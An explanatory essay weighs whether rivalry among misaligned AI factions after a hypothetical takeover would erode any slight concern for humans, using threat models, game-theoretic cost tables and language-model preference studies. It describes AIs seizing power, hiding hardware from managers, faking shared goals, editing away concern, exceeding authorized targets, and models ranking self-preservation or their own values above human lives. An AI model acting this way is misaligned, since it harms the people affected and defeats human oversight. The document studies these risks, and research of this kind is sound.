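# Whether competition among AI factions erodes any residual concern for humans

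## The claim and the situation it describes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain effective power over the world and people lose it. Most research on takeovers is about how likely one is and how to prevent it. A smaller debate concerns what would happen to people afterwards, including how that would depend on the number of AIs. One argument is that if several AIs were rivals after a takeover, competition would leave them unable to spare anyone, and any slight concern for humans that some of them had started with would go unused or disappear. A single secure AI, or a lasting alliance of AIs, could be kind to humans while giving up almost nothing.

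Nothing like this has happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists loss of control over AI as one of three great dangers of a race between the United States and China, along with defeat and war. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. In *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI tested whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Overstepping in this way is far from wanting power, and the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model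 Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), regards it as unproven that models can form a lasting goal of undermining human control.

### Who holds power, and how many of them

The AIs in this argument are *misaligned*, meaning that their goals differ from what their developers intended, enough that the AIs would act against those developers. For example, a system trained to run a company's data centers cheaply might instead learn the goal of acquiring as much computing hardware as possible, and hide spare machines from the managers who would switch them off. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds the condition that no other group of humans controls the AI. This excludes the case of a general who steals an AI and rules through it, where people's fate would depend on the general. The notes define takeover as such AIs seizing effectively all the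 power of Earth's civilization by means other than making bargains with people and mostly keeping those bargains.

Redwood Research expects that everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of industrial growth, if the AIs neither cared about humans nor had any outside incentive to keep them alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives a simple example in which an AI collects the sun's light for its own use and the Earth freezes, whether or not the AI wants anybody dead.

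So a great deal depends on whether the AIs have some reason to leave people alone. One such reason is *residual concern*, a weak preference that humans survive or do well, left in an AI whose main goals are about other things. Soares compares humans to horses. The car made most horses useless and their numbers fell steeply, but some remain because some people like having them. An AI with residual concern would regard humans roughly as those people regard horses. The concern has to be for humans themselves. An AI that kept people alive only because it expected aliens to pay for them, a possibility Redwood Research takes seriously, might behave the same way without having any residual concern.

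A *faction* is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that competes with others for power and resources. Two companies' AI systems, each running thousands of copies of itself and competing for the same power station sites, would be two factions. A *unified AI order* is a single AI, or a lasting coalition of AIs, that no rival can threaten. The two systems would form a unified order if they merged, or made a treaty that neither could break, and no one else could challenge them.

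The second notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a world in which all advanced agents had come to share the same values. The test is whether anyone can threaten it, so Bostrom would not count a world government with independent space colonies within reach. By the same test, a million AIs can form a singleton, while two AIs are still factions if they keep the peace only because neither is ready to attack.

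AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two situations "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism" in his December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He says nobody has much idea what the polytheistic world would be like.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Some misaligned AIs have residual concern for humans.
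2. When factions compete, a faction that acts on its concern loses ground to its rivals.
3. Factions that refuse to pay this cost win, or else the others change to match them.
4. A unified AI order has no rival to lose ground to, so it does not face this cost.
5. It would therefore act on its concern.

If all five hold, humans are better off under a unified order than among competing factions.

If two AI factions each build industry on Earth as fast as they can, the waste heat will kill people unless somebody slows down or builds shelters. One faction might care slightly about humans and give up a month to build the shelters while the other keeps going. A month's delay matters little to the AIs as a group, but it could decide the war against the faction that paused. For this reason Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher commenting on Soares's post, thinks conflict between AIs is the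 most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Without a rival, a faction would lose so little by waiting a month that even a slight preference for keeping humans alive could be enough to make it build the shelters.

The reasoning is a special case of an older worry about competition in general. In a January 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general form of this worry, as held by the blogger Scott Alexander. Whoever wins a competition gets power, and power has no built-in connection with goodness, so giving up goodness, or anything else one values, for power makes winning more likely. Alexander's solution was a singleton strong enough to end the competition. Carlsmith does not simply endorse this view. He cautions that one would first have to know how uncompetitive goodness is and how well agents smarter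 than humans would coordinate.

The same reasoning can start from AIs that are fairly nice. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025) grants that the first superintelligent systems may be somewhat kind, that defensive technology works, and that Earth starts out as a protected zone. He still guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later, because the early AIs would have to *stay* nice, and in a world with no dominant authority, evolution acts on whatever copies itself. The one way out he allows is for AIs that still care to agree on a permanent safeguard while they are strong enough to impose it. This would in effect create a unified order before the process described in premise 3 was complete.

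### Where the objections land

Most of the published dispute is about premise 1, that some misaligned AIs would care at all. Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In the comments on another of his posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Oliver Habryka doubts that a preference for respecting whatever weak creatures happen to exist would survive an AI thinking hard about what it wants. Christiano disputes this at length. If Soares and Habryka are right, misaligned AIs would have no concern for humans for competition to erode.

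Premise 2, that rivalry makes kindness a disadvantage, depends on conditions that may not hold. Redwood Research expects that very small amounts of motivation to spare humans would usually be enough to keep industrial growth from killing everyone. It makes an exception for a massive industrial race in which the AIs fail to coordinate and sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is right, premise 2 could be true and still rarely matter.

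Millidge disputes premise 3, the claim that the unsparing factions win or the rest come to resemble them. He points out that plankton compete ferociously, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. When one type spreads, its rivals do better by specializing against it. Competition also rewards cooperation, since a group that works together beats individuals who fight each other, and Millidge traces human kindness to this advantage. His argument gives good reason to doubt that competition leaves only identical power-seekers, but weaker reason to expect mercy for humans, because the first condition he lists for such values is roughly equal power, and humans would have almost no power after a takeover. A separate objection to premise 3 is that an AI could fight as ruthlessly as its rivals and put off its concern for humans until it had won.

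Soares makes a point about humans that counts against premise 4, that a unified order faces no such burden. A species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI with no rivals might kill people to keep them from building one. One commenter replies that guarding every living person with several AIs would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive, which seems right if the AI is as capable as the scenario assumes. The objection that an AI might be impatient is harder to answer. Redwood Research observes that an AI for which a month's delay is a serious loss has a reason not to wait for humans, and it would have that reason even without rivals.

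Premise 5 is probably the weakest. A secure winner could easily be kind, but that gives it no reason to be, and security will not create residual concern in a winner that has none. Even a winner that has some may not do what humans would hope. Redwood Research notes that people and organizations basically never do a good job on priorities that are extremely small, take few resources and are unlike the rest of what they do, and AIs might be the same. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?" more bluntly, with "Not in the way that matters." An AI's preferences can be slightly human-like in many ways, most of which do not lead to even a slightly nice future. For instance, it might like having something human around and replace the existing people with a version it prefers,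 which Soares counts as killing them.

### Three ways for concern to fail

A faction that lets people die may still care about them but be unable to act on that concern without losing ground to its rivals. For example, an AI at war might burn the biosphere for fuel even though it would rather not and would stop if the war ended.

Selection can also remove concern for humans without any AI changing its mind. *Selection* is change in a population that happens because some heritable traits lead to more copies or more resources than others. Suppose a hundred AIs build successors, and ten of them pass on a concern for humans that makes their lines grow slightly more slowly. After enough rounds, almost all resources belong to descendants of the other ninety, which never cared about humans.

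An AI could also remove its concern for humans on purpose. It might decide that rivals can exploit this concern, and then edit its own goals or build a successor without it. This differs from selection because an agent that has the concern chooses to end it. The choice is strange, since the concern itself is a reason against making it.

All three cases look alike from the outside while the fighting lasts, but their outcomes differ once it ends. A winner that has kept its concern no longer has rivals, so premise 4 applies to it and it can start sparing people at once, if any are left. If the war has killed everyone, that concern is useless unless the faction preserved people as uploads, meaning digital emulations of their brains. Redwood Research suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take far fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive, so a faction under pressure might manage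 it. If selection or deliberate editing has removed the concern, the winner will have resources to spare after the war but no wish to use them on humans.

The three failures also depend on different premises. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that concern can go unused during a war. Its removal requires something like premise 3, along with a reason to think that the AIs' goals change and not just their conduct. Evidence that AI goals are very hard to change would therefore give us reason to expect the concern to survive, but not to expect it to protect people during the war.

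### What the claim compares

The claim is that humans are more likely to survive an AI takeover that ends in a unified order than one that ends in rival factions. It would hold if the chances of survival were 90% and 10% respectively, but also if they were 2% and 1%, where humans almost certainly die either way. Even if humans survived, they would not regain control over the future. Redwood Research thinks AIs would more likely than not have a slight motivation to keep humans alive, but it still expects about half of all living people to die after a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%.

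The claim also leaves open which outcome is more likely. If *p* is the chance that a takeover ends in a unified order, the overall chance of survival is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and none of the five premises gives a value for *p*. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but that might happen only after humans are extinct.

Both *u* and *r* depend on how much concern there is to begin with, and a world with more AIs has more chances of containing some. Bostrom's warning about a bad singleton was that all the eggs are in one basket. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each AI independently has a 10% chance of residual concern. The chance that at least one of ten factions has it is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a lone ruler. This point in favor of rivalry is weaker than it looks, because a faction that cares would have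 to protect people from the factions that do not, while also competing with them.

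## What a weak concern for humans is, and whether misaligned AIs would have one

The argument depends on premise 1, that some misaligned AIs care slightly about humans. People who disagree about this premise often mean different things by caring slightly. An AI might set aside a small fixed share of its resources for humans, however rich it became. It might prefer that humans live, other things being equal, but give them up for anything it wanted a little more. Or it might follow a rule against killing people and otherwise ignore them. As long as sparing people requires little sacrifice, nobody could tell these AIs apart from their behavior.

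### What happens when the AI gets rich

Suppose an AI has a billion units of resources and can spare humanity by giving up one of them. Later its resources grow a billionfold. If sparing humans delays its expansion, and the delay makes it lose a fixed fraction of the galaxies it could have reached, then the amount it must give up also grows a billionfold, to a billion units.

Write *m* for the resources the AI puts into its main goals and *h* for those it spends on humans, with *m* + *h* = *R*. An AI that sets aside a fixed share *s* behaves as if it were maximizing

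(1 − *s*) ln *m* + *s* ln *h*.

Because of the logarithms, doubling the spending on humans adds the same amount of value whether that spending is large or small. The maximum lies where *s*/*h* = (1 − *s*)/*m*, which gives *h* = *sR*. If *s* is one hundred-millionth, then *h* is one hundred-millionth of *R*. An AI with a mild preference for human survival instead maximizes *m* + 10 if humans live and *m* if they die. An AI with a rule against killing maximizes *m* but considers only plans that kill nobody.

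| Kind of concern | Gives up for humans at the start (price: 1 unit) | Gives up after billionfold growth (price: 1 billion units) | Humans live after the growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 10 units | 10 billion units | Yes |
| Mild preference | Up to 10 units | Up to 10 units | No |
| Rule against killing | Whatever it takes | Whatever it takes | Yes |

The AI with the mild preference lets humans die even though it likes them as much as before, because sparing them now takes more resources. If that still took only one unit, the AI would have kept sparing them at any level of wealth. The rule against killing applies no matter how many resources following it takes, but it doesn't require the AI to provide what people need to live. An AI that distinguishes killing from letting die might therefore follow the rule and still let people freeze.

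A commenter on Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths describes an AI whose aversion to killing looks like a rule but works as a mild preference. The AI loses 1 point of utility for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use, so the 8 billion points it would lose by killing everyone equal what it would gain from 8 million stars. Our galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so the AI would kill everyone if sparing them slowed its expansion enough to lose even one such galaxy, although the commenter presents it as an AI that would accept a slower expansion to keep people alive.

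Another reader of the notes made the same point with the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper spends the whole budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that he uses "slight caring" differently, to mean that an AI would actually spend a billionth of its resources on humans, and would still do so after learning how much it had. He thinks such caring is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answer that this indifference to large numbers is a human quirk that would make a superintelligence less capable. Greenblatt's definition makes his claim clear but also more demanding, because merely liking humans no longer counts.

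### Would training leave any concern behind?

In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued about this in the comments under Soares's post on cosmopolitan values. Christiano asked whether an AI would spend around a trillionth of its resources on letting whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, or even to respect gods they are pretty sure do not exist.

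He argues that preferences form messily, so a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Training puts almost no pressure on a kindness too small to affect performance. The only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed are human, and by his estimate humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Nobody designed humans to be kind, so AIs might have some kindness even if nobody succeeds in designing them to be kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate people who are often kind, and then reward the AIs for seeming kind.

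Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents that AI training will not repeat. Christiano says Yudkowsky lists about ten of them. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favors, understood other people by imagining themselves in their place, and were not clever enough to track favors and kinship exactly. Soares's essay *niceness is unnatural* adds that people can often tell when someone wants a deal but does not care about them, and that such a person does worse as a result. An AI that its developers can inspect and alter is trained under quite different conditions.

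Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, then kindness has many possible sources, and other minds will probably have some of their own. Adding up many independent influences also makes extreme results less likely, so a long list is a poor reason to think humans are an outlier. I find this persuasive against the claim Christiano was attacking, that the probability of AI kindness is near zero. I find it much less persuasive as a reason to expect kindness, since the influences on an AI might all be weak or might make it less kind.

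Christiano does accept one argument for Yudkowsky's view. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano agrees that if they train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, it will eventually stop being kind.

The evidence from humans is also mixed. People spend some money on animal welfare and far more on raising animals to eat. Christiano answers that we kill cows because it helps us a good deal with something else, and that we would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. That is fair, but it means the kindness he is defending would protect humans only while AIs gave up little by sparing them.

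Much of this disagreement depends on how the AI goes wrong. Developers might aim for an AI that helps people and get one with a slightly wrong idea of help, which would probably still have some concern for people. Or the AI might end up with a goal unrelated to anything its developers wanted and pretend to share their goals. In that case, there is no particular reason for its goal to involve humans. Christiano's optimism fits the first case much better than the second.

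Habryka doubts that such kindness would survive hard thinking, even in an AI that starts out kind, because "existing," "weak," "agent" and "preference" may all turn out to be confused concepts. He compares them to the gods of the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that we do nothing for these gods and spirits, but we do not feel that we have given up a value, because we no longer think the concepts refer to anything real. An AI might come to see its early concern for humans in the same way.

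Christiano replied that this is a claim about where careful thought leads, and that it should apply to humans too. He does not believe that humanity, given enough time to reflect, would stop caring about almost all existing creatures. Greenblatt likewise found it implausible that most people would eventually want to end all human lives to use the resources for something else. Another participant pointed out that a kind agent has some influence over how its values develop, and would avoid a process if it foresaw a result that horrified it. That helps only if the agent can foresee the result. Habryka guesses that reflection on such concepts is chaotic, and that he might disagree even with other humans about where it should end.

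### Concern for something that is not quite us

Even an AI that keeps some concern for humans might replace them with something it likes better. Soares raised this danger in *But why would the AI kill us?*. In the debate with Christiano, he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could use the same $5 to satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise take the resources it had set aside for humans and use them for a related project it liked better.

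On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect this sort of distortion because an AI's preferences interact. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, because they also dislike suffering. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them. Partly instilling human values in an AI is therefore different from instilling all of them with a low weight.

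They also give examples of AIs that care about people getting what they want but understand this badly:

- It grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed.
- It keeps people under the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
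- It puts digitized human minds in a simulation and leaves them alone, and whoever first masters the simulation rules it forever.

Christiano thinks that most of these go wrong in a way ordinary kindness does not. If someone tries to help a creature and it hates the help, the normal response is to try something else. An AI does not need a full theory of human values to notice that people object to being killed. Soares replies that people might accept each small step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. This seems to me a good objection to expecting a happy future, but a weaker one to expecting survival, since "do not kill me" is an unusually clear request. Soares said the exchange had made him think it more likely, perhaps at least 1 in 1,000, that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

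Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness should not also have a trillionth of cruelty, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflict with our own. He thinks spite is less likely to emerge in AI training than in human evolution, because it would gain the AI nothing. The participant answered that developers might train AIs against one another to make them more competitive, which could produce spite. If so, people could be worse off under an AI that cared about them than under an indifferent one.

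### Two sets of numbers

In notes from September 2025, Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs in control would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that something, such as impatience or a race between AIs, would stop a small motivation from being enough. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He also gives about a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning that keeping people alive makes up more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about.

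The 85% includes AIs that would keep humans alive for payment as well as AIs with residual concern for them. The payer might be aliens that the AI expects to meet, or someone it can never contact. The second case is called acausal trade, in which each side works out what the other would do and acts on that. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated concern and trade separately. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans for their own sake to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on them. Only this estimate bears on premise 1. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would motivate that much spending, as long as the AIs care about acausal trade and no one else pays more for a different outcome.

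The commenter who proposed the 1-point penalty for killing has much lower numbers and cannot honestly go above 10–15% for the AI caring even a little for any reason:

| Reason to keep humans alive | Commenter's probability | Why so low |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from training | 1% | Real concern for humans needs many things to go right in alignment, and if they had, there would probably be no takeover |
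| Acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality who did align their AI | 1% | If humanity fails here, it probably fails in nearly all branches, and the few survivors have little to offer |
| Trade with aliens, acausal or in person | 5–10% | The aliens must mind the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for |

The two disagree by a factor of 35 about concern that comes from the AI itself. The commenter's reason for the 1% is that an AI that has seized power from humanity is one whose training failed, so we should expect less concern in it than in an average AI. When part of the training does work, the commenter guesses that 99 times out of 100 the result is something like crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work all day. But this treats alignment too much as a single success or failure. An AI could want power badly enough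 to take it and still dislike killing people, as many human coup leaders have. I would put the chance of such concern well above 1%, though I don't see how to choose between, say, 10% and 40% by argument alone.

### What language models choose when asked

Researchers can at least ask present systems what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and made them pick one of each pair. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and

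P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large gap in average utility makes the choice nearly certain, and a large spread makes it closer to a coin toss. The bigger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

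To compare lives, the researchers varied the number *N* of people saved in each group and fitted a curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utilities. Numbers of lives from two groups are worth the same to the model when the curves give them equal utility. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If these numbers describe the model's actual preferences, it has a concern for humans, but a rather distorted one.

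Part of the result comes from forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o compared lives in different countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one country, its answers again ranked the nationalities. When the scale included a fifth, neutral point, GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equal. A person forced to choose between two strangers might also show a slight pattern without thinking that one of them mattered more.

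The exchange rates also vary with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, asking each question either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Human life and self-preservation were among the least stable subjects. In the school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, compared with two in the video scripts and none in the other settings. The paper does not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects.

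To count as a goal, a preference also has to affect what a model does, and the evidence that these rankings do so is less favorable. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured how seven models ranked outcomes, most of them lives saved by religion, nationality or animal species. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who did not know what had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have worked harder, since the work they produced when plainly urged to do so won 76.8% of comparisons.

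However, in the same experiment, when the prize was something harmful, of a kind that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, the models' work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated prize. So at least some of what training teaches about harm carries over into behavior. What carries over resembles a rule against taking part in harm more than a wish to save as many people as possible. If concern survives in this form in later systems, the table of three AIs suggests it would hold up well as they grew richer, but would do little for people who needed active help.

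These experiments somewhat support Christiano's side. Models that learn from human writing rank saving a life above receiving money, across different developers and many ways of asking. But researchers cannot distinguish a fixed share from a mild preference using forced choices at ordinary stakes, because both lead a model to save the life when it gives up little by doing so. They would have to vary how much the AI already has and how much it stands to lose, and even then, a model saying it would give up a galaxy does not show that it would. Later systems may also learn less from imitating people and more from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward results. Some alignment researchers expect this to weaken whatever decency models now take from human text.

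## What it costs a faction to spare humans, with and without a rival

Whether an AI's weak concern for humans can save any of them depends on how much it must give up in its other goals to keep them alive. Premise 2 is that a rival increases this sacrifice. The estimates for an AI without a rival are so low that the sacrifice could grow a lot.

### The price in peace

The main drawback of sparing humans is delay, because the AI has to slow its industrial growth or build shelters. Christiano guesses the delay would be more like a month than a year. Redwood Research thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. People who expect a superintelligent AI to transform the world almost at once should expect a shorter delay, and Christiano reads their views as implying hours or days.

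A month's delay matters very little to an AI that plans to use the stars for billions of years, since a billion years contain 12 billion months. Redwood Research expects the delay to reduce the resources that AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources in total by killing humans. He includes burning the biosphere for energy, which would slightly speed up the AI's early growth, but he calls this a rounding error compared with the delay.

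An AI could use even fewer resources by preserving less. Leaving the Earth's environment in reasonable condition takes the most, though Redwood Research expects it to take under a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI that boiled the oceans but kept people alive in a shelter would use less. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less. Not everyone would call this sparing them, and Redwood Research counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

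These are guesses about machines that nobody has built, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the decision of an AI that values human survival as much as a millionth of all resources. If each month of delay loses a billionth of all resources, that AI would accept a delay of up to a thousand months, or about 83 years, to spare humans.

### What a rival changes

Christiano's worry about war depends on whether a delay affects everyone or only one faction. If all industry starts a few days late, almost as many stars remain to be used, but if only one faction starts late, its rival may take most of them. The second kind of delay is a *positional cost*, which matters because it puts one competitor behind another, even if it is tiny as a share of all resources.

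Suppose two equally strong factions each double their industry every year, and one stops growing for a month to build shelters for humans. It ends up about 6% smaller than its rival and stays that far behind for as long as both keep doubling every year. If they double every month instead, the same pause leaves it half its rival's size.

Redwood Research's exception for an uncoordinated industrial race rests on the same reasoning. Redwood also notes that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That would not protect people if even a few others did, unless the AIs coordinated or the slow ones were willing to fight the fast ones.

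A short calculation shows how much more concern a faction needs during a war. Suppose the winner gets everything, and let everything be worth 1 to the faction. Human survival is worth *w* on the same scale. The faction wins with probability *p* if it lets people die and *p* − *d* if it spares them. If it loses, its rival kills them, and nobody can bring them back. Letting people die is then worth *p*, while sparing them is worth (*p* − *d*)(1 + *w*). The faction spares them only if

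*w* > *d*/(*p* − *d*).

If sparing people lowers the faction's chance of winning from 50% to 49%, it will spare them only if it values their survival at about 2% of all resources or more. Without a rival, about a billionth is enough. The rival therefore raises the required concern by a factor of about 20 million.

| Chance of winning if it lets people die | Chance of winning if it spares them | Concern needed to spare them |
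|---|---|---|
| No rival | No rival | About a billionth |
| 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 50% | 49.99% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 49% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 2% | 1% | 100% |

To accept the same loss of one percentage point, a faction near defeat has to care about humans far more than a faction near victory does. In the last row, the faction would have to care about humans as much as about everything else combined.

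A faction with a concern of one millionth spares people in peace. In a war against an equal rival, it spares them only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than one in two million. If each faction's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and both factions double in strength every year, a faction that pauses for a month lowers its chance from 50% to 48.6%. Only a faction with a concern of at least about 3% would accept that. A faction with a concern of one millionth would pause for up to about a minute and a half, compared with 83 years if it had no rival.

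The result depends only slightly on the assumption that the rival would kill everybody. If the rival would spare the survivors, the condition becomes *w* > *d*, and the required concern falls only from 2% to 1%. The result depends much more on the assumption that nobody can bring people back, which would be false if the faction had stored them as uploads.

### When both factions care

The outcome can be just as bad if the rival has the same concern. Suppose each faction holds the territory where half of humanity lives and has a concern of one millionth, and the winner would spare any humans left. Abandoning its half of humanity raises a faction's chance of winning by one percentage point and lowers its rival's by the same amount. The table gives the value of each outcome to factions A and B.

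| | B spares its half | B abandons its half |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares its half** | A: 0.500001, B: 0.500001 | A: 0.4900005, B: 0.5100005 |
| **A abandons its half** | A: 0.5100005, B: 0.4900005 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by abandoning people. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and it loses only half a millionth, the value it places on half of humanity. The same is true for B, so both abandon people and their advantages cancel out. Each still has an even chance of winning, but all the humans are dead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a small example of a *multipolar trap*, a competition in which each party gives up something it values to stay competitive, and all end up worse off.

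An agreement that both sides could enforce would solve the problem, because neither would fall behind if both paused equally. They could stay separate and keep fighting, as long as they agreed on how to treat humans, as states have agreed not to use certain weapons.

Even a rival that cared nothing for humans could join such an agreement. An equal pause would not change its chance of winning, and a month's delay would reduce what it hoped to win by less than a billionth. A faction with a concern of one millionth could offer it a hundred-millionth of all resources to join, and both would gain. This works less well if most people live in one faction's territory, since that faction would then bear most of the burden.

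Enforcing the agreement is harder, because each side gains only a millionth from it and would refuse inspections that it expected to lower its chance of winning by even a thousandth of a percentage point. Retaliation also works only if the side that kept its word survives long enough to retaliate. If a month's lead decides the war, a faction that breaks the agreement may never face punishment. A reliable agreement is therefore hardest to make in the wars where people most need one.

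### Where the military losses would come from

The calculations treat *d* as a single number, but sparing people could weaken a faction in several quite different ways.

Stopping all growth for a month to build shelters for humans would set a faction back a long way if factions double quickly and an early lead decides the war. But the faction might be able to build the shelters with one percent of its factories while the rest kept expanding, and then it would fall behind by much less. Delay also matters less once the factions have taken all the resources within reach, because a rival can no longer use the time to claim them first.

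**A habitable climate.** People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If fusion plants or other new sources released heat equal to one percent of that sunlight, the planet would warm by roughly 2°C. That is 60 times the power people use today, and an industry that doubled its power use every year would reach it in about six years. Three or four more doublings would make much of the Earth too hot to live on.

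If a faction limited the heat from its own industry but its rival did not, it would do little to protect people, because both share one atmosphere. It would have to build cooled shelters, persuade its rival to limit heat too, or defeat that rival. A faction gives up almost nothing to keep the climate livable if most of its industry is in space, or if the war ends before industry has grown much.

**Land and energy.** A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts in food. Growing that food takes much more energy, because crops capture little of the sunlight that falls on them and livestock use up most of the energy in their feed. Farms and pastures cover more than a third of the world's land. Two factions competing to cover the ground with solar panels would both want that land. But less than half a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so factions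 that collected sunlight in space would lose very little by leaving the whole planet alone.

**Power and food systems.** At the start of a war, an AI's data centers might draw electricity from the same grid as hospitals and water pumps. A faction that spared the grid to protect people would leave its enemy's computers running. It might also have to feed cities using trucks and fuel it needed at the front. These could be among the largest disadvantages of sparing humans early in a war, and they would shrink as each faction built power plants and supply lines that people did not depend on.

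**Limits on weapons.** Machines do not catch diseases, so a faction would lose little by refusing to release a plague against a rival that ran entirely on robots. It might lose a lot if the rival still needed human technicians. Redwood Research worries that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for instance with a pandemic. Other limits depend on geography, since doing without large bombs is easy if the enemy's computers are in a desert but hard if they are in the middle of Tokyo.

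A faction that spares people would have to guard against them, because they could sabotage it, help its rival or build another AI. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Redwood Research expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure power without killing. It guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, setting aside cases where industrial growth kills everyone.

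Protecting people from a rival could be much harder than guarding against the people themselves, because the rival can choose which city to attack and the defender has to protect them all. But living people are sometimes useful. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies while it was still gaining power. Sparing people would then raise its chance of winning, and *d* would be negative.

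**Human shields.** A rival could put its computers under a hospital. A faction with a concern of one millionth would attack anyway, unless holding its fire made almost no difference to the war. A faction with a concern of 10% would hold its fire even if that lowered its chance of winning from 50% to about 45.5%, so its rival would have a good reason to take hostages. Shields therefore work best against the factions that care most, which gives those factions a motive to get rid of their concern.

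### When the loss might be close to zero

Nearly all these losses are largest early on, while the factions are still on Earth and depend on the same things people do. Among very advanced factions, *d* might be close to zero. Keeping people alive would then take a small share of each faction's strength and cause no delay.

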